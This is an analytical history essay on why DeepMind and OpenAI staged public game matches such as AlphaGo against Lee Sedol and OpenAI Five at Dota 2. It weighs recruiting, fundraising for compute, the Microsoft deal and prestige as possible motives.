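Computing power also attracted researchers. Sutskever estimated in 2017 that DeepMind had rented 5,000 graphics chips from another part of Google for AlphaGo, when OpenAI had only 600 in total. An expert who watched AlphaGo play could tell that DeepMind was willing to back a single project on a large scale. Computing power was still a draw in 2025, when Zuckerberg said that having the most compute per researcher helped Meta (formerly Facebook) in "attracting the best people" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

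A win also suggests that the lab might succeed at its larger goal. Researchers who believe AGI is coming may want to work at the lab that builds it, and a new lab has more need than an established one to show that it could.

Showcases also reach people whom papers miss, such as a talented student or a programmer in another field who may never read a machine learning paper but could easily hear about a computer beating a champion. On the day OpenAI launched, Musk advised its staff to look for brilliant people who had not finished a degree and to hire them before they made a breakthrough.

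Publicity can also lead a lab to lose staff, since it shows rivals whom to poach. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that 13 of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 authors had left DeepMind by August 2026.

### Apple starts publishing

Apple is a useful comparison because it had plenty of money but kept its AI research to itself until late 2016. Cult of Mac quoted the computer scientist Richard Zemel calling the company "off the scale in terms of secrecy". In his February 2016 list, Brockman described Apple as "a bit desperate" and doubted that anyone good was accepting its $550,000. Brockman was a competitor repeating gossip, but LeCun, another competitor, made a similar point publicly that autumn. According to Business Insider's *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research*, he said Apple's closed approach could make it harder to hire the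 best people.

Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became Apple's director of AI research in October 2016. At NIPS that December, he showed a slide that read "Can we publish? Yes. Do we engage with academia? Yes.", as reported in domain-b's *Apple to start publishing its AI research* (2016). Apple's first paper, on improving AI systems by training them on simulated images, came out the same month. Apple had submitted it on November 15 (Reisinger, 2016, *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper*), so the company had changed its position on publishing before Salakhutdinov announced it.

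Some reporters were surer of Apple's motive than others. SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016) attributed the aim of attracting and keeping talent to Salakhutdinov himself. Engadget's *Apple will publish its AI research* (2016) offered the same reason as its own best guess. Apple may also have hoped to learn from academics, but recruiting is the most likely explanation, since Apple gave up its long-standing habit of not publishing shortly after hiring a professor to build up its research.

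### How far hiring explains the showcases

Apple's example supports only part of the recruiting view, because the company made itself more attractive to researchers by publishing papers, without staging a match against a human champion. If papers were enough, a lab that feared a race could have recruited through conferences and journals without seeking newspaper coverage.

But a match gives away less than a paper, because it mostly shows that something is possible and not how to do it. A lab that planned to share less of its science, as Sutskever did, might therefore want to recruit with demonstrations instead of papers. By January 2018 Brockman was telling Musk that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers, although he did not say that demonstrations were meant to replace them.

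In the same memo, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only on comp", meaning pay. If he was right, another showcase would have done little for hiring unless it also brought in money. The Dota 2 match five months earlier may have already removed people's other doubts. But Brockman was defending his record to an unhappy donor, and a shortage of money was a more comfortable explanation than a lack of interest in OpenAI.

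There is little evidence that any one showcase increased hiring. In July 2017, a month before the Dota 2 match, OpenAI had 55 people and Sutskever planned to have 120 by January 2019. In March 2019, the company that employed most of OpenAI's staff had around 100. OpenAI therefore grew quickly after the match, but no faster than Sutskever had planned before it. Headcount is a poor test, though, because it depends on a lab's budget as well as on how many good people apply.

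A better test might use hiring data like those Nolan reports for DeepMind, from an analysis by the company Zeki Data, which tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind was hiring about 12 such people for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring only about two. Its hiring weakened as it tightened its rules on publishing, as the recruiting view predicts. But its staff also blamed rivals' cash offers, the appeal of stock in OpenAI and Anthropic, and a shift from open-ended science to products. The figures cannot separate these causes, and the comparison concerns papers more than showcases.

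Testing whether showcases helped labs recruit would require monthly figures on applications, offers and acceptances at each lab from 2013 to 2022. A jump in applications to DeepMind after AlphaGo's match in March 2016 would be weak evidence if applications to Facebook's lab jumped too, since the match may have drawn people into the whole field. When a lab published a paper and staged a match weeks apart, the dates could help separate their effects. Stern's method of comparing the offers each researcher received would be better still. If researchers with several offers accepted a larger pay cut to join a lab just after its showcase than just before, the showcase had made the lab more attractive.

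Recruiting also explains the labs' publicity better in some years than in others. According to OpenAI's tax filings, salaries made up 59% of its spending in 2016 and 51% in 2017, but only 26% in 2018. Its salary spending fell from $14.6 million in 2017 to $13.2 million in 2018, while its other spending rose from $14 million to $38 million.

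## OpenAI's Dota 2 project and the search for money and compute

By 2018, OpenAI was spending most of its money on things other than people. Much of it presumably went on compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI systems. Another possible explanation for the showcases, then, is that labs staged them to help pay for compute. A lab can cite a famous victory when it asks a donor or a cloud-computing company for help. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 is the best case for testing this explanation, because many emails about money survive from the same months as the matches.

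### How the program learned to play

In Valve's game Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls a character, called a hero, who fights, gathers gold and buys equipment. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Players see only the map near their own team's units and buildings, so they have to guess what their opponents are doing elsewhere.

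Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared Dota 2 with chess and Go. OpenAI's program acted about 20,000 times in a typical 45-minute game, while a chess game lasts about 80 moves and a Go game about 150. At each step it chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, compared with the usual 35 or so legal moves in chess and 250 or so in Go.

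The program learned by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with rewards for good results. It practiced against copies of itself, a method called self-play. The latest version played itself in 80% of games and an older version in the rest. It is hard to tell from a win after 45 minutes which of the program's thousands of actions helped, so OpenAI also rewarded it for smaller gains, such as collecting resources, and subtracted the other side's gains. The training software then adjusted the program's neural network to make the more successful actions more likely.

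Self-play is useful because the opponent improves as fast as the program does. In a June 2017 update for Musk, which OpenAI (2024) later published, Sutskever called it a key path to AGI. He argued that a group of agents can keep improving without limit because each still has to outsmart the others, however intelligent they all become. But the agents need a lot of practice. In June 2018 OpenAI reported that its program was playing 180 years' worth of Dota a day, on 256 graphics chips (GPUs) and 128,000 processor cores.

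### The matches

OpenAI started with a simpler form of the game, one player against one. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), its bot barely won its first game against a semi-professional tester on July 8, 2017. A month later, in the week of The International, Dota's annual world championship, the bot beat the professionals Arteezy 10–0 and SumaiL 6–0. OpenAI considered Arteezy the best player overall and SumaiL the best at one-on-one. On August 11 the bot beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion, 2–0 on the tournament's main stage.

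The bot still had weaknesses. OpenAI let visitors to the tournament play more than 1,000 games against it, and they found three kinds of tricks that worked reliably. One was to lure a growing crowd of computer-controlled soldiers around the map until the bot's tower fell. Three weeks earlier, Sutskever had told Musk in an email that unconventional strategies could no longer beat the bot (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). He may well have believed it, but OpenAI's progress reports to its main donor were evidently a little too optimistic.

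OpenAI then built a program called OpenAI Five to play the five-a-side game. The table lists the main matches and the compute OpenAI had used for training by each one. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion calculations per second.

| Date | Opponents | Result | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 11, 2017 | Dendi, one against one | Won 2–0 | 8 |
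| August 5, 2018 | Five strong players, four of whom had been professionals | Won 2–1 | 35 |
| August 22, 2018 | paiN Gaming, a professional team | Lost | About 100 |
| August 23, 2018 | A team of Chinese stars | Lost | About 100 |
| April 13, 2019 | OG, the reigning world champions | Won 2–0 | 770 |

The match on August 5, 2018 was an exhibition. According to OpenAI (2018), 100,000 people were watching the livestream at once. The program won the first two games in under 25 minutes each and lost the third after the audience deliberately gave it a bad set of heroes. It faced much better players at The International later that month. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) describes both games there as close for the first 20 to 35 minutes, after which the humans took a clear lead.

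OpenAI beat OG the following spring without needing a new idea. It attributed the improvement to eight times as much training compute, which it got by training the program for longer. The match used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

A few days later OpenAI opened the program to the public for four days. Berner and colleagues report that it played 7,257 games and won 99.4% of them, though 29 teams beat it. That figure counts as wins the 3,140 games that the human players abandoned partway. Without those games the win rate is 99.0%, which probably understates the program's performance slightly, since people mostly quit when they were losing.

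Training for the OG match took nearly a hundred times as much compute as training for the Dendi match. The figure of 770 covers only the chips that adjusted the neural network, which accounted for about 30% of the training cost. OpenAI also had to pay for the machines that ran the games and chose the program's moves.

### Cheap compute in return for publicity

OpenAI had relied on discounted computing from early on. Amazon's cloud division had sold it $50 million worth of compute for $10 million, according to an internal Microsoft presentation from August 2016 that GeekWire reviewed. Nadella had noticed Amazon's name among the donors within hours of OpenAI's launch and asked his staff whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part.

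Microsoft saw the end of the Amazon contract as a chance to host OpenAI on Azure, its cloud service. The presentation listed what Microsoft might gain: "thought leadership" in AI, a "halo effect" for its new GPU service, and developers who did not yet use Azure. Under the terms that Altman forwarded to Musk in September 2016, OpenAI would get compute with a list price of $60 million for $10 million, over three years. In return, Microsoft proposed joint publicity, including an announcement by Altman and Nadella at a Microsoft conference, and wanted OpenAI to "evangelize" several Microsoft products.

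Musk replied that this made him feel nauseous. Altman said he had had the same reaction and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the evangelizing. Musk accepted the deal provided that Microsoft did not use it in active messaging, saying it would be worth far more than $50 million not to look like part of Microsoft's marketing. Altman had also complained to Musk that Amazon was being difficult about marketing commitments.

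So both cloud companies wanted publicity as part of the deal, even though OpenAI had no famous results yet. They were presumably interested in its founders' fame and its future. An impressive public demonstration could make OpenAI's endorsement more valuable. Musk's attitude to OpenAI endorsing Microsoft changed once he needed more compute.

### The summer of 2017

The Dota project made OpenAI's shortage of compute urgent. Sutskever told Musk in his June 2017 update that every Dota experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores. He wrote that the five-a-side game would need experiments at least ten times as large, and that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within one or two months. Musk asked for the least expensive way to ensure that compute was not a constraint.

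He then called Nadella and asked for 10,000 servers with the latest chips. Afterwards he wrote to his colleagues that the Dota project would be a major opportunity for Microsoft to promote Azure. He was now using publicity for Microsoft as a selling point for the project, though he had objected to helping the company promote itself nine months earlier.

On July 12 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a longer note about what OpenAI needed to do to build AGI. The first item was to have the best AI results each year. He also wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, at a cost of up to $18 million over the next year. He thought OpenAI could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. He wrote that increased funding needs would "come lockstep with increased magnitude of results".

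Sutskever had just explained that the results OpenAI could get depended mainly on its compute, so in his account the money comes before the results. He did not quite propose using impressive results to raise money, but he was writing to Musk, OpenAI's main donor, and the sentence reassured him that more spending would bring a bigger achievement. That gave OpenAI a reason to produce results that a donor could appreciate, though not necessarily to produce them in public.

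OpenAI's leaders met Musk the next day and discussed how to publicize the Dota result. Brockman summarized the meeting in text messages to Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between. Brockman wrote that Musk had agreed to announce the result around The International and had suggested a match against the best player from the winning team. Brockman preferred this to OpenAI's existing plan, which was to announce in advance that the bot had beaten the best one-on-one player and then let people try it at a terminal. Musk had also told them to do what they needed to about GPUs. They had discussed merging with Cerebras, a chip start-up, and whether OpenAI should stay a nonprofit, and Musk was going to ask someone for a donation.

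One meeting therefore covered both the match and money, but Brockman listed them as separate items and did not suggest in his messages that the match would help raise funds.

At 9:17 p.m. on August 11, after the bot beat Dendi, Musk emailed Brockman, Sutskever and Altman to ask for a meeting or call the next afternoon. "Time to make the next step for OpenAI," he wrote. "This is the triggering event." The released text does not identify the event, and the opening line is redacted. OpenAI linked the email to the match in its 2024 commentary. That link is an inference, but a good one, because Musk wrote on the night of the win and the published emails contain no other candidate.

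OpenAI interprets the "next step" as forming a for-profit company, which Musk and the others negotiated over for the following six weeks. If that is right, the match affected when the talks began, but the idea came earlier. Three weeks before the match, Brockman had written to Musk that OpenAI should combine AI research and hardware in a for-profit starting in 2018.

### Microsoft's answer

Nadella also emailed his congratulations that day. According to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*, Musk promised in reply to make sure people knew about Microsoft's help. OpenAI thanked Azure in a post five days later. Altman used the occasion to propose a big partnership with Microsoft on the five-a-side game, which would need something like $300 million of compute at Azure's list prices. He wrote that OpenAI could fund some of it, "but not that much".

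Microsoft executives' reactions to this became public at the trial in May 2026. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* gives a full account of their emails from August 2017 to January 2018. The executives were writing only to one another, so they had little reason to flatter OpenAI.

Brett Tanzer reported that Microsoft had expected to lose $15 million over three years on the 2016 deal, and that OpenAI was going to use up its allowance in half that time. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, was still willing to lose money on a second deal if Microsoft could reasonably treat the loss as a marketing expense, but he said he wouldn't "take a complete bath." He thought that attention from "someone like Sam and Elon" would help Azure, and he worried that Microsoft's marketing staff were taking Nadella's guidance against "machines beating humans" too literally.

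A few days later, Zander estimated that the new deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million more than the existing contract, which he called a non-starter and "huge even for Microsoft". In an email quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*, he told Nadella that the deal would make sense only if it brought in at least $500 million of extra revenue that Microsoft could not gain more efficiently.

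IBM had valued the publicity from its first Kasparov match at more than $250 million, so $150 million was not an absurd price for a famous victory. But IBM built and owned Deep Blue. If OpenAI Five beat the world champions, most of the credit would go to OpenAI rather than to Microsoft for renting it the hardware.

Altman then proposed a cheaper deal in which OpenAI would work with Microsoft's Xbox division and share its technology in exchange for more sponsorship of its Dota research. The Xbox team was interested, but not enough to pay for the $35 million to $50 million of extra Azure credits OpenAI wanted.

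In January 2018 Nadella raised the subject again. He had heard that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was on the verge of big breakthroughs in AGI, and he could see that OpenAI was pushing AI harder than Microsoft's own teams. Yet Microsoft was only renting OpenAI discounted machines and learning nothing from its work. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI" and did not think Microsoft had earned much marketing benefit. The Dendi match, for which OpenAI had publicly thanked Azure, had taken place five months earlier.

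Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, agreed that the deal made no financial sense. He wrote that Altman was focused on gaming and beating human champions, "perhaps motivated by DeepMind". Horvitz suspected instead that Musk wanted to alarm people. Shum was guessing too, and his last visit to OpenAI had been about a year earlier, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026). But other evidence supports him. *Elon Musk’s OpenAI Bot Beats Pro Gamers* (Albanesius, 2017) quotes a tweet in which Musk called Dota vastly more complex than chess and Go, the game behind DeepMind's most famous success. At the end of January 2018, Brockman told Musk that there had been only two major demonstrations of working systems in the previous five years, DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's Dota bot.

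The strongest argument for Microsoft to pay was the fear of losing OpenAI to Amazon. Scott could imagine OpenAI's people leaving "in a huff" and disparaging Azure on their way out. Zander's worst case was that they would do that, then produce a big innovation and share it with Amazon. Scott also noted that OpenAI was gaining credibility among AI researchers very fast, but he was not sure its goodwill was worth what it was asking.

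Microsoft turned down the Dota deal, so OpenAI went to Google. Musk's lawyers have claimed that Nadella agreed to provide more discounted compute after Musk's call in 2017. Nadella may have agreed to a smaller deal for the one-on-one bot before Microsoft refused the far larger request. OpenAI Five, then OpenAI's best-known project, ran on rented machines in Google's cloud, even though Altman had wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first.

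### The capped-profit company and Microsoft's billion

Musk left in February 2018, convinced that OpenAI could not keep up with Google without a drastic change. Brockman had told him, in reply to one of his warnings, that potential funders had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. This was a practical reason to give them something to invest in.

On December 17, 2018 Altman sent Musk a list of what OpenAI planned to show next:

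- a final Dota tournament early in 2019, against any professional team that wanted to play, for a large cash prize and with no restrictions on the game
- a robot hand solving a Rubik's cube, doing pen tricks and rotating Chinese balls
- later in the year, two robot hands on two arms
- in language, short stories and "a good dialogue bot"

He also mentioned a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft, and said that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years even if it grew aggressively. Nine days later Musk said that without a dramatic change, OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google, and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Musk was the funder who knew most about OpenAI's demonstrations, since he had followed the Dota project closely and had just read about a year's worth of future ones, but they had not convinced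 him.

In March 2019, OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns. OpenAI has said it saw no other way to raise enough capital while still being able to give AGI to humanity. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and doubted that it was very constraining or altruistic.

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and could add another billion later. GeekWire reports that in return, OpenAI made Azure its exclusive cloud service and licensed its technology to Microsoft for commercial use. In their joint announcement, the companies talked about democratizing AI and keeping safety at the center, but Microsoft's executives had privately discussed more specific reasons for the deal.

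*A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) describes what Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that June. Scott said he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" of some of the work at OpenAI and Google's labs, which Confino takes to mean DeepMind's work on Go. He began to take the labs more seriously when they used the infrastructure they had built to make language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. He became "very, very worried" when he looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google. One of Microsoft's language models had taken about six months to train because the company's infrastructure was not good enough. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood to explain why he wanted the deal.

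Nadella later testified that he and Scott had judged OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than other approaches. Gates had wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI instead. Hood expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn much more from selling it computing power than from the capped return on Microsoft's investment.

Dota is not among these reasons. The win over OG came in April 2019, between the launch of the new company and the Microsoft deal, so it may have helped Altman make his case. But he was already working on moving OpenAI's computing to Microsoft the previous December. Games probably helped less directly, by giving OpenAI practice in training on a very large scale. According to Scott, the combination of large-scale infrastructure with language changed his mind.

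His fear of falling behind is also relevant to racing, because OpenAI got its $1 billion from a company worried about Google's lead, and the money made OpenAI a stronger competitor to Google.

### Did OpenAI choose Dota to raise money?

In its April 2019 post, OpenAI gave another reason for taking up the game. It had wanted a problem that existing methods could not solve, so that it would have to improve them. It expected to need more sophisticated algorithms, and was surprised to find that it mainly needed scale. By 2024 it was citing Dota as the project from which it had learned how much compute it would need. If this is right, the project created the need for money, and people who see it as a way of raising money have reversed cause and effect.

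The private emails fit this account well. In his updates, Sutskever treated Dota as one of several experiments in a serious attempt to reach AGI through self-play. OpenAI had also started downloading expert players' games in November 2016, long before the talks about a for-profit company. After beating OG, it used another 150 petaflop/s-days to train a second version from scratch, to find out how much time it had saved by repeatedly modifying the first version instead of starting again. The new version won more than 98% of its games against the old one. OpenAI staged no match for it and reported the result in a technical paper, where an investor who only followed the news was unlikely to see it.

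The research account does much less to explain why OpenAI went on stage. Professionals were useful testers. On August 7, 2017, one of them, Pajkatt, won a game by buying an unusual item early, and OpenAI added the item to the bot's training. But by August 10 the bot had beaten the two players OpenAI considered the best in the world. Dendi, its opponent on stage, had a lower rating than either, and OpenAI described him as an "old-school crowd favorite". Beating him could teach the researchers very little, so OpenAI must have played the match mainly for people to see it.

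The same is true of the timing in 2018. OpenAI announced in June that it hoped to beat top professionals at The International in August, and admitted that it might fail. A team interested only in research could have waited until the program was ready, but OpenAI kept to the tournament's dates and lost twice. It also switched to a less familiar version of the rules under a week before the first game, partly because players had made clear that this would be more exciting.

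OpenAI wanted to reach potential recruits as well as funders. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), which announced the win over Dendi, ends with an invitation to apply for a job, as do its posts about the 2018 tournament and the 2019 OG match. OpenAI didn't ask for money in any of these posts, but that is weak evidence against the money explanation, because a lab would be unlikely to seek $300 million on its blog. Altman asked for that sum in an email, after a congratulatory message about the match gave him the opportunity.

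The best evidence that OpenAI's leaders expected demonstrations to bring in money is still Brockman's journal entry of November 2017, in which he hoped for a "totally diff world" after two demonstrations. He wrote it after Microsoft had rejected Altman's first proposal. Two months later he told Musk that OpenAI's software team should combine algorithm development, public demonstrations and safety over the next three years. He thus treated demonstrations as one of the lab's main tasks, although he did not say there whom they were for.

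OpenAI did not get what it hoped for, however. The Dendi match led to a conversation with Microsoft that ended in a refusal, and the later investment was based on other work. The one large gift with an obvious connection to the game came from Gabe Newell, the head of Valve, who gave OpenAI more than $20 million, according to PC Gamer. Newell may have become interested because of the bot, but he could also have had other reasons, and PC Gamer does not say when he gave the money.

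Dota would also have been a strange choice for a lab that mainly wanted to raise funds. Altman wanted the $300 million for the next match, and OpenAI would have needed to ask for less if it had chosen a cheaper demonstration. OpenAI more likely chose the game for research and then publicized it to attract both recruits and funders. If it had not needed money, it would probably still have built the bot, and might still have taken it to The International to attract engineers. But Altman would have had much less reason to respond to Nadella's congratulations by proposing an even bigger match.

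## DeepMind's game matches as science and prestige

DeepMind needed its showcases to raise money much less than OpenAI did, because Google bought it at the start of 2014 for £400 million, or $658 million. Google then put nearly a billion dollars a year into DeepMind's London research, Mallaby said at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. DeepMind staged its most famous match two years after the sale. Hassabis and his colleagues said that they used games to do science. The matches also brought them and Google a great deal of prestige, and some of the staging is hard to explain except as a pursuit of it.

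### Why DeepMind used games

Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo*, the post that introduced the program, that games are "the perfect platform for developing and testing AI algorithms quickly and efficiently". Games cost little to run, and a program can play thousands of them without hurting anyone. Researchers can tell from the score whether a change to the program has helped, and they can compare its play with that of good human players.

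Go's difficulty also made it useful. It has more possible positions than there are atoms in the universe, so a program cannot search them all, and strong players rely on what Hassabis called "intuition and feel". In 2015 the best programs still played like amateurs. Jon Diamond, quoted in the British Go Association's *AlphaGo Match against Fan Hui*, had expected to wait at least five to ten years for one that could beat the top players.

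DeepMind cared how its programs won. Deep Blue's programmers had turned grandmasters' knowledge of chess into rules, which were no use for anything else. DeepMind wanted programs that learned for themselves, so that the same method might work on other problems. The morning after AlphaGo first beat Lee Sedol, Hassabis told Byford in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future* that DeepMind cared about games only as far as they helped its main research. After the match, DeepMind wrote on Google's blog that the public test had been "about more than winning at Go", and named climate change and disease diagnosis as problems that general-purpose AI might eventually help solve.

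Winning at Go was good evidence that DeepMind's learning methods were powerful, but much weaker evidence that they would be useful elsewhere. A Go program has the exact rules, can play as many practice games as its developers can afford, and always gets a clear result. Doctors and climate scientists rarely have these advantages. Chris Maddison, a doctoral student who worked on AlphaGo, thought that researchers could treat many problems in science and medicine as searches among possible solutions. But he also said, in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, that AlphaGo "can't even tie its shoelaces". AlphaFold, DeepMind's later program for predicting protein shapes, is a better test of the methods' usefulness beyond Go.

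### From Atari to Go

DeepMind's Atari system used reinforcement learning, starting from random actions with only the screen and the score as input. According to *Book Review*, an essay on Mallaby's book in the newsletter Millicosm, a crowd at the NIPS conference in December 2013 watched the system play Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. By 2014 DeepMind's algorithms had learned dozens of Atari games, and the company published the work in *Nature* in February 2015.

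Learning Go this way is harder, because the score in most Atari games changes often, while a Go player gets only a final result.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo in stages. It first trained a "policy network", a neural network that suggests moves, on 30 million moves from games between human experts. The network learned to predict the expert's next move 57% of the time, compared with a previous record of 44%. AlphaGo then played thousands of games against itself and used reinforcement learning to find better strategies than those it had copied. A second neural network, the "value network", learned to predict the winner from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo searched ahead from the current position, using the policy network to choose which moves to explore and the value network to evaluate the resulting positions.

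AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against other leading Go programs. In October 2015 DeepMind invited Fan Hui, the European champion, to its London office, where AlphaGo beat him 5–0 in a private match. No program had previously beaten a professional without being given a head start.

DeepMind kept the result secret for more than three months. According to Wikipedia, it delayed the announcement until January 27, 2016 to coincide with a paper in *Nature*. Hassabis hinted at the result on October 21, 2015, when he told an old opponent from games tournaments that there would be "quite a big surprise" about Go in a few months (De Toffoli, 2015, *Transcript of Demis Hassabis Interview with Dario De Toffoli*).

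AlphaGo's contests with individual professionals varied a lot in how public they were:

| Date | Opponent | AlphaGo's result | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Fan Hui, European champion | Won 5–0 | DeepMind's office, with no audience |
| March 2016 | Lee Sedol, the top player of the previous decade | Won 4–1 | A hotel in Seoul, live online and on television |
| January 2017 | Several of the world's best players | Won 60–0 | Online, under a pseudonym |
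| May 2017 | Ke Jie, the world number one | Won 3–0 | A summit in Wuzhen, China |

### The event in Seoul

DeepMind announced the match with Lee on the same day that *Nature* published the paper. In a press release the following month, Google DeepMind (2016) said that Lee and AlphaGo would play five games in seven days at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul for a $1 million prize. DeepMind would stream the games on YouTube, and television channels would broadcast them in Korea, China, Japan and elsewhere. One professional would commentate in English, and four others would take turns in Korean.

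A copy of the release on the British Go Association's website includes planning notes that Google probably did not mean to publish. The organizers planned press conferences around every game, collected comments from Go players, a professor and a Korean singer, and listed questions that reporters might ask. One question was about the widespread belief that Google would be the winner even if AlphaGo lost, because the match would strengthen the company's position in AI. Listing the question does not prove that publicity was their motive, but the organizers clearly knew before the match that people saw it as good publicity for Google whatever the score.

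Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, opened the press conference in front of hundreds of journalists. "The winner here, no matter who wins, is humanity," he said (Garlock, 2016, *Humanity the winner at Deep Mind Challenge Match, Google Chief Says*). Hassabis was more modest, telling the journalists that real human-level AI was many decades away and that "we're still playing games".

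AlphaGo won the first three games and the match. In the second game it played a move, now known as move 37, that it estimated a human had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. Commentators called some of AlphaGo's moves beautiful. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had rated just as unlikely. DeepMind gave the prize money to UNICEF and to organizations that support Go and science education.

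After the first game, a Google representative told Hassabis that more than 3,300 articles about him had appeared in Korean overnight. Estimates of the audience vary widely, perhaps because only some include television. The University of Toronto reported that 60 million people in China watched the first game, while the magazine The World of Chinese reported 280 million live viewers. In *The Concept of ‘Cat Face’*, Taylor (2016) wrote that tens of millions watched online. Even the lowest figure is very large for a board game. A documentary, *AlphaGo*, followed in 2017.

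Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepMind "cleverly" staged the match with "all the media they can find", and offered the $1 million "just to lift the excitement". In his account, DeepMind wanted to cause ten times the sensation of Kasparov's match against Deep Blue. Mallaby was summarizing his book a decade later, so the wording is his and not DeepMind's. But he had interviewed Hassabis at length, and his remarks about showmanship are more believable because he generally takes a favorable view of Hassabis's motives. In the Council's *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, he describes Hassabis's goal as "scientific enlightenment, not money or power".

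### What DeepMind stood to gain from prestige

In its early years DeepMind had no product. Mallaby recounts that when investors asked where the product was, Hassabis would say he was working on the biggest invention in human history. A program that learned to play Breakout on its own was one of the few things he could show them.

Bidding for DeepMind had probably begun before the company demonstrated its Atari system at NIPS. The sale to Google followed within weeks, and the two companies are unlikely to have negotiated a $658 million deal from scratch in that time. Google may have seen the system privately and been impressed, but the public demonstration probably mattered less. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, seems to have helped start the bidding by boasting about the company to Google's co-founder Larry Page. *Book review*, a LessWrong forum essay on Mallaby's book, adds that Facebook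 offered more than Google. Hassabis turned Facebook down because Zuckerberg did not seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

Once Google owned DeepMind, Hassabis had to keep its executives willing to pay for research with no obvious product. He told Byford in 2016 that DeepMind had "a pretty free rein". Another Google AI group, Google Brain, already had its work in products such as photo search. AlphaGo instead gave Google a reputation for leading the field, and it advertised Google's hardware. Hassabis mentioned in his January 2016 post that DeepMind had made "extensive use of Google Cloud Platform", the kind of credit Microsoft hoped to get from OpenAI.

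A famous victory could plausibly have helped DeepMind protect its budget and independence, though nobody has produced a document showing that it staged the match for that reason. If that was the aim, the match had limited success. The LessWrong essay describes considerable tension between Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, around 2017, and Mallaby devotes a chapter to Hassabis's long, unsuccessful attempt to separate DeepMind from Google.

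Rivalry with Facebook, which was developing its own Go program at the time, may also have mattered. But DeepMind kept its win over Fan Hui secret for three months while it waited for *Nature* to publish, which was a big risk if its main aim was to announce first. The wait suggests that DeepMind particularly wanted recognition from scientists, a form of prestige that newspaper headlines alone could not provide.

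Hassabis led DeepMind from its founding until he stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. His character probably influenced which projects it chose and how it presented them. According to the Millicosm essay, Hinton called Hassabis the only person he had ever met who was more competitive than Hinton himself. Fortune (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that he took doing his best to mean working to the point of "complete exhaustion, just prior to near-death". He had been one of the world's best chess players for his age before he gave up the game as a career. When DeepMind's AlphaZero became the strongest chess player in the world, he told Whipple (2018), in *Probably the smartest brain in Britain*, that he was now "world champion by proxy" and that there was "probably some unfinished business". He was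 half joking, but the remark suggests that winning at games still mattered to him personally.

Hassabis's love of games also fits the scientific explanation. He won the Pentamind, a championship for all-round games players, five times. In the 2015 interview, he said that many chess champions would not have been good at other games, and that an all-round player's skill lies in transferring knowledge quickly from one game to another. DeepMind was trying to build programs with a similar skill. Hassabis could have enjoyed the contests and still believed that they were the right experiments. In Hassabis and Manyika, a published conversation, he describes himself as a scientist first and gives AlphaGo as an example of building something to prove a hypothesis. He may also have wanted credit, even if Mallaby is right that he was not after money or power. Most scientists care whether others notice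 their achievements, and Hassabis told De Toffoli that he wanted "to do achievements".

### What a scientific test required

Even if DeepMind had wanted only to find out how good AlphaGo was, it would still have needed to play Lee or someone of similar strength. AlphaGo was beating other programs almost every time, so more games against them would have taught the researchers little. Maddison said that without a human opponent, it was hard to know whether measurements against other programs were even accurate. Fan Hui held the second-lowest of nine professional ranks and was far weaker than Lee. Aja Huang of the AlphaGo team told other Go programmers that the match would show whether a program was finally "stronger than any human" (quoted in a reply by Persson, 2016).

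The result was also uncertain. Professionals who had studied the games against Fan Hui gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10% chance of winning each game against Lee, while Hassabis had been telling people the match was 50-50. AlphaGo would win by exactly 4–1 about once in 2,200 matches if its chance in each game was 10%, and about once in six if it was 50%. Its actual 4–1 win was therefore roughly 350 times as likely on Hassabis's estimate as on the professionals' upper estimate. The professionals had judged AlphaGo by its play in October, and five games were enough to show that it had improved a good deal since then.

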